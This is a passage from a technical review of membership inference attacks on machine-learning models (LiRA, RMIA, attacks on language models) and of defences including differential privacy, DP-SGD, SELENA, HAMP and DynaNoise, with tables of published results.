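Carlini and colleagues re-ran the earlier attacks on the same networks. One of these, by Long and colleagues, makes guesses for only the tenth of records with the most unusual features. The table gives the share of members each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its accuracy, both as percentages.

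| Attack | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3 | 59.6 | 1.6 | 74.5 |
| Modified entropy (Song and Mittal) | 0.1 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 77.3 |
| Threshold for each record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7 | 56.3 | 7.4 | 69.1 |
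| Unusual records only (Long and colleagues) | 2.2 | 53.5 | 4.7 | 54.5 |
| LiRA | 8.4 | 63.8 | 27.6 | 82.6 |

Ranking the older attacks by accuracy almost reverses their ranking by confident identifications. On CIFAR-10, Long and colleagues' attack has the lowest accuracy but confidently identifies more members than any other attack before LiRA. LiRA identifies 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which means about 2,100 correct identifications and 25 false ones among 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members.

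Carlini and colleagues describe LiRA as ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found a little under four times as many members as the best earlier attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The tenfold gain appears at 0.001%, where LiRA found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members and 11.2% of CIFAR-100 members, while no earlier attack found more than 0.1% and 0.9%. That rate allows 0.25 false positives per 25,000 non-members, which in effect means no mistakes. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia sentences, the gain was slight, from 1.1% to 1.4% of members at the 0.1% rate.

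Most of the improvement came from combining existing ideas. On CIFAR-10, giving each record its own threshold raised the loss attack from 0% to 1.7%. The rescaling then raised it to 1.9%, fitting the bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying the target with mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. The attack works nearly as well when the attacker's data doesn't overlap with the target's training set, or when the shadow models have a slightly different design, but it is weaker when the attacker's data comes from a different source. Each CIFAR network takes six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes about 26 hours on one machine.

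### Attacks that need fewer models

Twenty-six hours is affordable, but the bill grows with the size of the target. With only two shadow models, LiRA does little better than guessing, as Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri found in 2024 when they introduced RMIA (the robust membership inference attack). RMIA needs between one and four. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, write its score for a record $q$ as

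$$\varphi(q) = \log\frac{f(x_q)_{y_q}}{\bar c_q}, \qquad \text{score}(q) = \Pr_z[\varphi(q) - \varphi(z) > \gamma]$$

where $f(x_q)_{y_q}$ is the target's probability for the correct label, $\bar c_q$ is the average probability that the shadow models give it, $z$ is a random record from the population and $\gamma$ is a margin. The average replaces LiRA's four fitted numbers, which is why a few models suffice. If the shadow models give the asthma patient's correct label 0.43 on average, $\varphi$ is log(0.70 / 0.43) = 0.49. If that beats 97 of 100 random records by the margin, the score is 0.97.

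RMIA counts each comparison as a win or a loss, however large the difference. Niu and colleagues also use the size of the difference. They compute LiRA's ratio for the candidate and for each random record, then turn each difference into a p-value, the chance that two non-members would differ by at least that much. The score is the average of $\tan((0.5 - p)\pi)$ over all comparisons. A weak win with $p$ = 0.4 adds 0.3 to the sum and a strong one with $p$ = 0.01 adds 32, so a few strong comparisons can outweigh many weak ones.

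Their tests used up to 254 shadow models. The table gives the percentage of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Shadow models | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the record | LiRA | 3.27 | 11.60 | 4.78 |
| | RMIA | 4.35 | 12.66 | 6.83 |
| | Pairwise ratios | 4.45 | 16.81 | 7.12 |
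| Without the record only | LiRA | 1.33 | 2.73 | 1.31 |
| | RMIA | 4.03 | 10.79 | 5.46 |
| | Pairwise ratios | 4.56 | 15.82 | 7.04 |

The new attack is clearly ahead on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, its lead over RMIA when both use every model is a fifth of the standard deviation between target models, so it could be chance. The offline version of LiRA does surprisingly badly. Carlini and colleagues had reported that it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, it found 3.3% of CIFAR-10 members at that rate, while the full version found 10.3%. An attacker who can't train on the candidate record should probably use one of the newer attacks.

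### Auditors and outsiders

These figures assume a threshold that gives exactly the desired false-positive rate on the target model. The model's owner can find that threshold because they know which records are members. An outsider has to choose one using shadow models and hope that it carries over to the target. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* calls these situations audit mode and attack mode, and adapts each attack to run in both. The table gives attack accuracy in percent. The quantile attack trains a single extra model, which predicts how confident the target would be in each record if that record were a non-member.

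| Attack | CIFAR-100: audit | CIFAR-100: attack | CIFAR-10: audit | CIFAR-10: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.2 | 67.5 | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| RMIA | 75.3 | 74.3 | 56.5 | 53.6 |
| Modified entropy | 82.0 | 80.3 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| Quantile | 80.5 | 80.5 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

Song and Mittal's 2020 modified-entropy method beats LiRA everywhere in this table. But the researchers trained only five shadow models, and LiRA weakens quickly with fewer than 64. The table also measures accuracy, which LiRA was not designed to maximise. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, in audit mode, RMIA found 9.4% of members, modified entropy 8.9%, LiRA 2.5% and the quantile attack 0.2%. RMIA or a simple threshold is therefore the better choice for an outsider who can train only five models, while an owner who can train 256 and wants to find the worst leaks has good reason to use LiRA.

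For a copyright holder who wants to know which works trained a model, missing one is worse than a false alarm. For this purpose, the framework measures the share of non-members an attack can rule out while missing only 0.1% of members. On CIFAR-100, the modified-entropy attack ruled out 61% and LiRA 2%.

### Strong attacks on language models

Most researchers cannot train hundreds of copies of a large language model, so they had mostly tried weaker attacks without shadow models. These often did no better than guessing. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they used text from before the model's training cut-off date as members and newer text as non-members. An attack can score well this way by recognising the age of the text.

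Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, using 128 shadow models per attack. In the realistic setting, each model made one pass over its data and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. LiRA beat guessing at every size, but its AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. Larger models were consistently more exposed when the training data was fixed at 8.3 million documents, but not when it grew with model size.

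Training on the same data more than once made the attack much more effective. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the data. When the model trained twice on half of the data, which takes the same amount of computing, the AUC was 0.74. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the tenth. Documents processed late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and long documents were often easier to detect than short ones.

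Even the most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, in a test where half of all candidates were members. If only 10% had been, about 22% of those identifications would have been right. Extracting any of the 713 would also have been impractical, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Evidently, an attacker can sometimes detect that a document was in the training data without being able to reproduce it.

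Hayes and colleagues used LiRA with a single loss for each document, which discards information. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) kept the loss on every token and modelled how the losses vary together. For 128 tokens, they had to estimate 8,256 variances and covariances from a few dozen shadow models. To make this feasible, they used a standard statistical method that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern, and shared one set of covariances between members and non-members. They tested the attack on a small network and on Pythia 1b, a language model with a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for seven passes over personal conversations.

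At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the new version found up to 87.5 times as many members as the plain one. That multiple makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is, because the plain version found barely more than 0.01% of members, and 87.5 times 0.01% is under 1%. The attack did better on planted canaries. When these were sequences of random tokens, its best version found more than 95% of them in both models.

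These repeated passes are a better guide to fine-tuning on a small private dataset than Hayes and colleagues' single pass over a huge collection of web text.

### The case that the threat is small

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, who argue that people can usually deny being in a training set, go further in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. They set five conditions for a real threat:

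- Membership must reveal something sensitive with certainty.
- The target must not be overfitted, by their 10-point limit.
- The target's test accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result.
- At least 95% of the accusations must be correct when 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack must be affordable.

They then checked 13 well-known attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge the target model, only seven had a target that was both accurate and not overfitted. Only 16 of the 61 met the standard for precision, the share of accusations that are correct, and eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. No attack met every condition. LiRA and RMIA met the precision standard on most datasets, but failed on the quality of the target models or on the computation required.

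This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it doesn't show that the attacks would fail on better models, since hardly anyone had tested that. The cost test is also strict, because it rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as expensive, whether that means a 26-hour job on small image classifiers or a hopeless attempt to copy a commercial language model.

The same three researchers and Mona Khalil ran the missing experiment in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They trained classifiers on image and shopping data, first as Carlini and colleagues had, then with more varied image alterations, dropout and stronger L2 regularisation, and finally by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy and the share of members that LiRA found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, both in percent.

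| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: found | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: found | Purchase100: accuracy | Purchase100: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2021 | 93.6 | 10.3 | 69.3 | 15.8 | 94.9 | 4.5 |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1 | 2.7 | 68.2 | 3.1 | 93.2 | 0.8 |
| Regularisation and pretraining | 97.0 | 0.5 | 83.6 | 2.4 | not tested | not tested |

Ordinary good practice thus removed most of the leak with little or no loss of accuracy. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why. The paper derives upper limits on LiRA's advantage, which rise with the model's overconfidence and fall when the data is inherently unpredictable. Regularisation and pretraining reduce the overconfidence.

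An outsider, who has to set thresholds using shadow models, does worse still. For the strongly regularised CIFAR-10 network, thresholds meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, and the rate varied widely between targets. In that case, 91% of accusations would be correct if 10% of candidates were members, and 67% would be correct if 1% were. With pretraining, the 91% fell to 71%. Retraining the models with different random choices also produced very different sets of records flagged as vulnerable at the strictest thresholds, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable.

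### What the most exposed person is owed

Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset, however it performs on the rest, and Rossi and colleagues apply the same standard. By this standard, a low average is not reassuring by itself. The 0.5% of members found in the pretrained CIFAR-10 network could mean that every record runs a slight risk, or that about one record in 240 is almost certain to be exposed and the others are safe.

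Some evidence suggests that a few records are very exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to CIFAR-10's training set and measured the distance between LiRA's two bell curves for each. The distance was close to zero for ordinary images, larger for photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection, and much larger for images with wrong labels. The random-token canaries in language models are an even more extreme case. Planted records like these overstate the danger to a typical patient, but passwords, identity numbers and rare diagnoses can be just as unlike the rest of the training data. The 2026 re-test of LiRA averaged over ordinary benchmark records and included no planted outliers.

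Retraining a model changes which people the attack identifies, but this doesn't protect those exposed by the one released model an attacker faces. The change matters more to the model's owner, who can't find the people at risk by auditing a single training run and removing their records.

Certainty is also a demanding standard for harm. Jebreel and colleagues require an attack to shift the attacker's belief significantly and its accusations to be at least 95% correct. But a shift from 1% to 67% is very large, and an insurer could act on it without proof. Jebreel and colleagues concede that such accusations may still single people out for further investigation. Their evidence does support the claim that most people in a large, well-regularised training set face little risk from current attacks.

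Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer advise owners whose data doesn't meet the conditions under which disclosure is certain to avoid protections that reduce accuracy, and suggest that regulators could relax their requirements. An owner who follows this advice is relying on averages, so anyone whose training set includes a few very unusual people would first have to run the attack on those people's records.

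## Differential privacy and the later defences, tested on the most exposed records, 2016 to 2026

Running a strong attack on the most unusual people's records shows how exposed they are to that attack. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve against any record, so the model's owner doesn't have to guess who is exposed or what an attacker might try. It usually lowers the model's accuracy, though, and most defences proposed since MemGuard give up the mathematical guarantee to avoid that loss.

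### A limit on every attacker

Training involves chance, such as the random starting parameters, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that $D$ contains one extra record. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

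and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A small $\epsilon$ means that the extra record hardly changes which models are likely. The other number, $\delta$, allows for a small chance of failure and is often $10^{-5}$. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. An algorithm that picks one of 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's whole record satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$.

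The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let $S$ be the set of models that would make the attacker guess "member" for the extra record. If the record was in the training set, the attacker guesses "member" with probability $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$, which is the true-positive rate for that record. If it wasn't, the probability is $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$, which is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

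$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\epsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and an $\epsilon$ of 2, the attacker can identify the record at most 7.39 × 0.1% = 0.74% of the time. At an $\epsilon$ of 8, the same formula gives 298%, which is no limit. Applying the definition to the guess "non-member" gives a second limit, but at this $\epsilon$ it rules out only true-positive rates above 99.97%.

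The table ignores $\delta$, which adds about 0.001 percentage points when it is $10^{-5}$. The last column combines the two limits and equals $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$.

| $\epsilon$ | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An $\epsilon$ of 2 protects against confident identification much better than its 88% limit on attack accuracy suggests. An attacker could reach that accuracy only by wrongly labelling about 12% of non-members as members.

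The limit applies even to attackers who have the parameters, because $S$ can be any set of models. It also applies to anything the owner later computes from the model without going back to the data. The limit is weaker for people with several records. If a patient has three letters in the training set, the definition applies three times and an $\epsilon$ of 2 becomes 6 for that patient, which raises the highest true-positive rate in the example from 0.74% to about 40%.

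### How DP-SGD trains a model

Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016. It changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. Pick a random batch $B$ of training records.
2. Compute the gradient $g_k$ of each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a fixed maximum $C$, shrink it to that length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to the total for every parameter. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
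5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters in the opposite direction.
6. Keep a running total of the privacy lost over all the steps, which gives the final $\epsilon$.

In one formula, with $\xi$ as a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve, steps 2 to 5 are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\left(\sum_{k \in B} g_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_k \rVert_2}\right) + \sigma C\, \xi\right)$$

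Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.66 for pneumonia, 0.24 for bronchitis and 0.10 for asthma, and the three logits are the parameters. If the patient has pneumonia, the gradient is (−0.34, 0.24, 0.10), with a length of 0.43. If the patient has asthma, it is (0.66, 0.24, −0.90), with a length of 1.14. Clipping to a maximum length of $C$ = 0.5 leaves the pneumonia gradient unchanged and shrinks the asthma gradient to (0.29, 0.11, −0.39). Clipping therefore mostly limits the influence of records that the model gets badly wrong, which are the ones it would otherwise have to memorise. The noise then hides whether any one record contributed.

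The noise does more damage in larger networks. With a million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise has a length of about 1,000 × $C$. The 2,048 gradients in a large batch add up to at most 2,048 × $C$, and to far less if they point in different directions.

### The cost in accuracy

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* gives recent figures for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, including how well a strong attack worked on the 24 most vulnerable target images. It measures the attack's advantage as 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

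| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.55 |
| DP-SGD's network design, no privacy noise | 80 | 0.37 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ = 64 | 68 | 0.31 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ = 16 | 62 | 0.23 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ = 8 | 57 | 0.21 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ = 4 | 51 | 0.24 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ = 1 | 30 | 0.27 |

Once $\epsilon$ is below 8, the attack advantage stops falling, probably because the measure uses only the size of each difference, so chance differences never average out to zero.

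The best published accuracy at an $\epsilon$ of 8 is much higher, at about 81%, but it requires hundreds of passes over the data. It is still 9 points below the ordinary network, and the guarantee at that $\epsilon$ allows almost perfect identification. Wang and colleagues found that DP-SGD took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training for the same number of passes on CIFAR-10, and reached only 44% accuracy, against 89% for the ordinary model.

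Owners with public data can do better by training on it first and using DP-SGD only for the private records. Some organisations instead accept weak guarantees, with an $\epsilon$ of around 50.

### Defences that gave up the guarantee

After MemGuard, several researchers tried to get most of the protection with fewer drawbacks. One group of defences makes the model less confident. RelaxLoss, by Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), sets a target for the average loss on each batch. If the target is 0.6 and a batch has a loss of 0.8, training proceeds normally. If the loss is 0.4, the parameters are moved in the opposite direction to raise it. This keeps training records from reaching the very low losses that reveal they were used in training. In their title, Chen, Yu and Fritz describe the method as a defence "without losing utility".

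HAMP, by Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), makes the model less certain by training on softened labels, which give the correct class less than full probability, and by penalising confident predictions. It also replaces the model's real scores with random ones that keep the same ranking, so 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 might become 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26.

SELENA, the ensemble defence that did better than early stopping on the Texas hospital data, trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. For each training record, it collects predictions from ten models that didn't train on that record. It then trains a final model on those predictions, a technique called distillation. The final model should respond to its training records as if they were new, because the predictions it learned from came from models that hadn't trained on them.

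In data-free distillation, the final model never trains on real records. A generator makes synthetic images tuned to a first model, which was trained on the private data, and the final model learns from the first model's outputs on those images. Some papers on this method argued that it was private because the synthetic images did not visually resemble the real ones.

In *MIAShield*, Jarin and Eshete proposed splitting the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. When a query arrives, the service checks whether the record belongs to one of the parts. If it does, the service leaves out the model trained on that part and combines the answers of the others. The service can recognise records by an exact fingerprint, by a looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes to an image, or with a classifier trained for the purpose. The crudest option is to drop whichever model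 is most confident.

Jarin and Eshete reported that MIAShield reduced seven attacks, some of which used only predicted labels, to about 50% accuracy on three image datasets and lowered model accuracy by at most 1%. They also reported that it withstood attacks they designed with knowledge of the defence. That is a stronger test than MemGuard's, though the figures are averages over all records. An attacker who altered an image enough to avoid a match, but not enough to change the prediction, would still reach the model that had memorised the original. The defence therefore depends on how well its matching works, and the service has to keep fingerprints or a classifier derived from the private records.

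### A defence that leaks one person and passes the test

Aerni and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluations of such defences were flawed because they averaged over the whole dataset, used weak attacks or failed to adapt strong ones, and compared the defences with poor versions of DP-SGD. None of the five evaluations they examined included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

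They illustrated the averaging problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't. This exposes that person completely and protects everyone else. Yet if an attack makes guesses about a whole dataset $D$, its true-positive rate is at most

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

If a defence exposes one person in a dataset of 50,000 records, the leak adds at most 0.002 percentage points to an attack's average success rate. Adding more records makes the defence look more private without protecting that person any better. Carlini and colleagues had improved on this by measuring how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging few non-members, but that figure is also a share of everyone in the dataset.

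Ordinary models show a milder version of the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure the risk to each image. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA (the likelihood-ratio attack) identified about 4% of members overall. It identified the most vulnerable image as a member in 99.9% of the networks trained on it, but found only 63% of members across the 500 most vulnerable images. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

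### Canaries in place of 20,000 networks

Few researchers can train 20,000 copies of a model to test one defence. Measuring a 0.1% false-positive rate for a single record takes well over 1,000 training runs, because false positives at that rate are too rare to count in fewer. Aerni and colleagues trained only 64 models per defence by pooling the attacker's guesses on 500 canaries, which are records planted in the data and designed to be about as exposed as the most vulnerable natural record. Each canary was in half of the models, and the other 49,500 training images were in all of them. That gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a 0.1% false-positive rate corresponds to 16 non-members wrongly identified as members.

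The canaries must not share a pattern that the model could learn. If all 500 were photographs of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and would be less likely to memorise any one of them. Images with random wrong labels share no such pattern. On undefended networks, 500 mislabelled images gave almost the same result as the most vulnerable natural image.

They then adjusted the test to each of five defences. They left out MemGuard and adversarial regularisation because earlier work, including Song and Mittal's 2020 re-tests, had already shown how to get around them.

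- **HAMP.** The canaries were mislabelled images. Because HAMP scrambles the scores, Aerni and colleagues replaced LiRA's score with one based on labels. They queried 18 altered copies of each image and noted which ones the model labelled correctly. A logistic regression model, trained on the shadow models' answers, turned this pattern into a membership score.
- **RelaxLoss.** They used standard LiRA on mislabelled images, since the defence trains in a fairly ordinary way and doesn't disguise its outputs.
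- **SELENA.** They used standard LiRA, but with mislabelled images that had a duplicate elsewhere in the data.
- **Data-free distillation.** They used standard LiRA on mislabelled images. They tried to build a stronger attack and failed.
- **Self-supervised learning.** This method first trains an encoder, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier then learns the labels from the encoder's outputs. Nobody had designed it as a membership defence, but a standard attack finds little because it looks at the final classifier, which does little of the memorising. The adapted attack measured how similar the encoder's outputs were for altered copies of an image, on the expectation that members would score higher.

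The self-supervised models hardly memorised wrong labels, giving the wrong label to only 1.3% of the mislabelled canaries they had trained on. Aerni and colleagues therefore used ImageNet pictures, which look unlike those in CIFAR-10, as canaries instead.

SELENA has a proof that its ensemble reveals nothing about a record when queried on that record alone, but the proof doesn't cover queries on other records. For example, a training set might contain a photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" and a nearly identical photograph. When the owner collects predictions for the second photograph, the models that didn't train on it may have trained on the mislabelled one, so they predict "dog". The final model learns the mistake from them. An attack found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries when they had no near-duplicates. It found 52.7% when each duplicate was in only half of the training sets, and 99.7%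 when the duplicates were always present.

SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found similar pairs in CIFAR-10, including two birds that closely resemble each other, one of them labelled "airplane".

### What the stronger test found

The table gives the percentage of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, first with standard LiRA on ordinary images and then with the adjusted test on canaries.

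| Training method | Ordinary images | Canaries | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13.4 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| HAMP | 2.1 | 28.5 | 88.0 |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2 | 74.1 | 88.6 |
| SELENA | 6.8 | 52.7 | 92.9 |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3 | 72.2 | 91.8 |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8 | 40.6 | 88.1 |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0 | 65.0 | 88.4 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ about 3,600 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 88.3 |
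| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ about 180 million | 2.2 | 9.5 | 91.1 |
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon$ about 1.1 billion | 4.8 | 63.2 | 91.8 |

The adjusted test found 7 to 56 times as many members as the standard test for the methods without a guarantee. Data-free distillation was the best of these methods on ordinary images but one of the worst on canaries. Although it used synthetic training images, it evidently still passed on the wrong labels that its first model had memorised.

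The figures are not perfectly comparable. The attack on the self-supervised models used the encoder's parameters, while the other attacks used only outputs. HAMP probably leaks more than 28.5%, because standard LiRA found more than twice that share when the researchers turned off the score scrambling. The experiments used only CIFAR-10.

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked far less than any of the other defences, and a tenth as much as HAMP. The version with 91.1% accuracy leaked a third as much as HAMP. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, using recent improvements such as averaging the gradients over several altered copies of each image and averaging the parameters over time. The 88% version used a noise multiplier of 0.2. That was the largest Jia and colleagues had tried when they found MemGuard better than DP-SGD, though they had not compared accuracy on new images.

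DP-SGD's advantage disappears near the top of the accuracy range. At 91.8% accuracy it exposed 63.2% of the canaries, while SELENA exposed fewer and was a percentage point more accurate. Neither result would be acceptable for medical records. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no method can protect the most exposed records at such high accuracy without public data. This fits Feldman's argument that the last few points of accuracy come from memorising rare examples.

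### A guarantee of 180 million

An $\epsilon$ of 3,600 or 180 million places no limit on any attack, so the case for this kind of DP-SGD, like that for RelaxLoss, rests on experiments. Aerni and colleagues call it a purely heuristic defence. They tested it with three kinds of canary (wrong labels, ImageNet pictures and images of a uniform colour) and kept the worst result. They used standard LiRA because they knew of no adapted attack that does better when the attacker sees only the final model, though a future attack might.

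Some of the protection may also come from things other than the noise. In the near-duplicates experiment, changing the network design to suit DP-SGD cut the attack's advantage from 0.55 to 0.37 before any noise was added, though it also lowered accuracy by 10 points. At a multiplier of 0.00625, which gave the $\epsilon$ of 180 million, the noise is tiny compared with the clipping limit, so clipping and a short training run of 16 passes may provide most of the protection.

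Results from canaries also give a minimum for the real $\epsilon$. Finding 2.7% of them at a 0.1% false-positive rate requires an $\epsilon$ of at least ln 27, or about 3.3, while the proven upper limit for that model is 3,600. One reason for the difference is that the proof covers an attacker who sees every training step and chooses the worst possible data. It would be risky to assume that the real $\epsilon$ is close to the minimum, because Feng and Tramèr came near the theoretical limit by tampering with a pretrained model before the victim fine-tuned it. The margin below the limit therefore depends on nobody having tampered with the model in this way.

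The argument for defences without proofs is that demanding a proof can be too strict. Aerni and colleagues note that engineers rely on the AES cipher and the SHA-3 hash function, which have no proof of security, even though slower methods with proofs exist. The comparison is fair in principle, but engineers trust AES because it has withstood decades of attacks by people who did not design it. The defences in the table had mostly faced attacks chosen by their own designers.

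In *Paper highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines blames incentives for this. He argues that someone who invents a defence gains nothing by attacking it harder, because doing so can only make the paper less convincing. He also finds it surprising that DP-SGD did best with mathematically meaningless settings.

DP-SGD has a practical advantage over the other heuristics. An owner who decides that the data needs a real guarantee can use the same software with more noise and accept the loss of accuracy, whereas an owner using RelaxLoss or SELENA would have to replace it.

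### Output-side defences in 2025 and 2026

Work on defences that need no retraining has continued. In 2025 Wang and colleagues tested their version of MemGuard for encrypted predictions against existing attacks. The table gives attack accuracy in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CH-MNIST | Location | Texas100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 57.6 | 68.9 | 77.0 | 98.9 | 78.0 |
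| Neural network, with defence | 50.3 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| LiRA, no defence | 62.0 | 82.6 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| LiRA, with defence | 44.1 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 71.0 | 72.6 |

The defence almost defeats the neural-network attack, the kind MemGuard was designed to stop, but makes no real difference to LiRA's accuracy on Location and Texas100. The 44.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not show that the defence works there either, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 55.9% of the time. The defence does make it harder to identify members with confidence. On Location, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA finds nearly 10% of members without the defence and less than 1% with it.

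Wang and colleagues designed their version to withstand attackers who repeat a query or count its steps, but left label-only attacks out of scope.

Forough and Haddadi (2026), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, argue that MemGuard may fail against an attacker who adapts to its noise. Their alternative, DynaNoise, estimates each query's risk from the entropy of the model's output, adds random noise to the logits in proportion to that risk, and then smooths the result with a temperature setting. They report that DynaNoise, which avoids MemGuard's long search, adds 1% to prediction time, while MemGuard makes predictions about 199 times slower.

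The DynaNoise paper also proposes a score called MIDPUT, which combines how much a defence reduces the success of attacks with how much accuracy the model loses. DynaNoise had the best MIDPUT on two of three datasets, scoring 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on a ten-class selection from ImageNet. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, it scored 0.04 and another defence scored 0.07. The attacks included LiRA. But a single score for a dataset, like average attack accuracy, can't show what happens to the most exposed records.

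DynaNoise does not address label-only attacks, and it assumes that attackers can't repeat a query many times. If they can, averaging 100 answers makes the noise ten times smaller. Forough and Haddadi suggest storing each answer and returning it when the query is repeated, similar to what MemGuard does with its hash. An attacker could still send slightly different copies of the record. Liao and colleagues' defence for models that check code also adds noise to a finished model's outputs, and hides some of them.

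None of these methods changes what the model has memorised, and neither DynaNoise nor the defence by Wang and colleagues addresses the attacks that were most effective against MemGuard.

### Near-copies that hide the original

The shields in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* work in the opposite way, by adding training data. For each record they wanted to protect, the researchers added eight slightly altered copies, such as shifted versions of a photograph, with the same correct label. The attack's advantage on the 24 most vulnerable images fell from 0.55 to 0.11, while test accuracy stayed at 90%. No DP-SGD setting they tried achieved both results. The same researchers designed the adapted attacks that failed against the shields.

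The explanation is that each further copy teaches the model less. In the simple model of learning that the paper uses, the difference the original record makes after $k$ copies, as a share of the difference it would make alone, is

$$\frac{\lambda(1+\lambda)}{(k+\lambda)(k+1+\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda$ = 3.5, which best fitted the experiments, one copy leaves 64% of the difference and eight copies leave 11%. The measured difference fell further, to about 7%.

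Copies of a record protect it only if their labels agree with it. Wrongly labelled copies raised the attack's advantage by 0.24. Under the SELENA defence, a duplicate of a mislabelled image made that image easier to identify.

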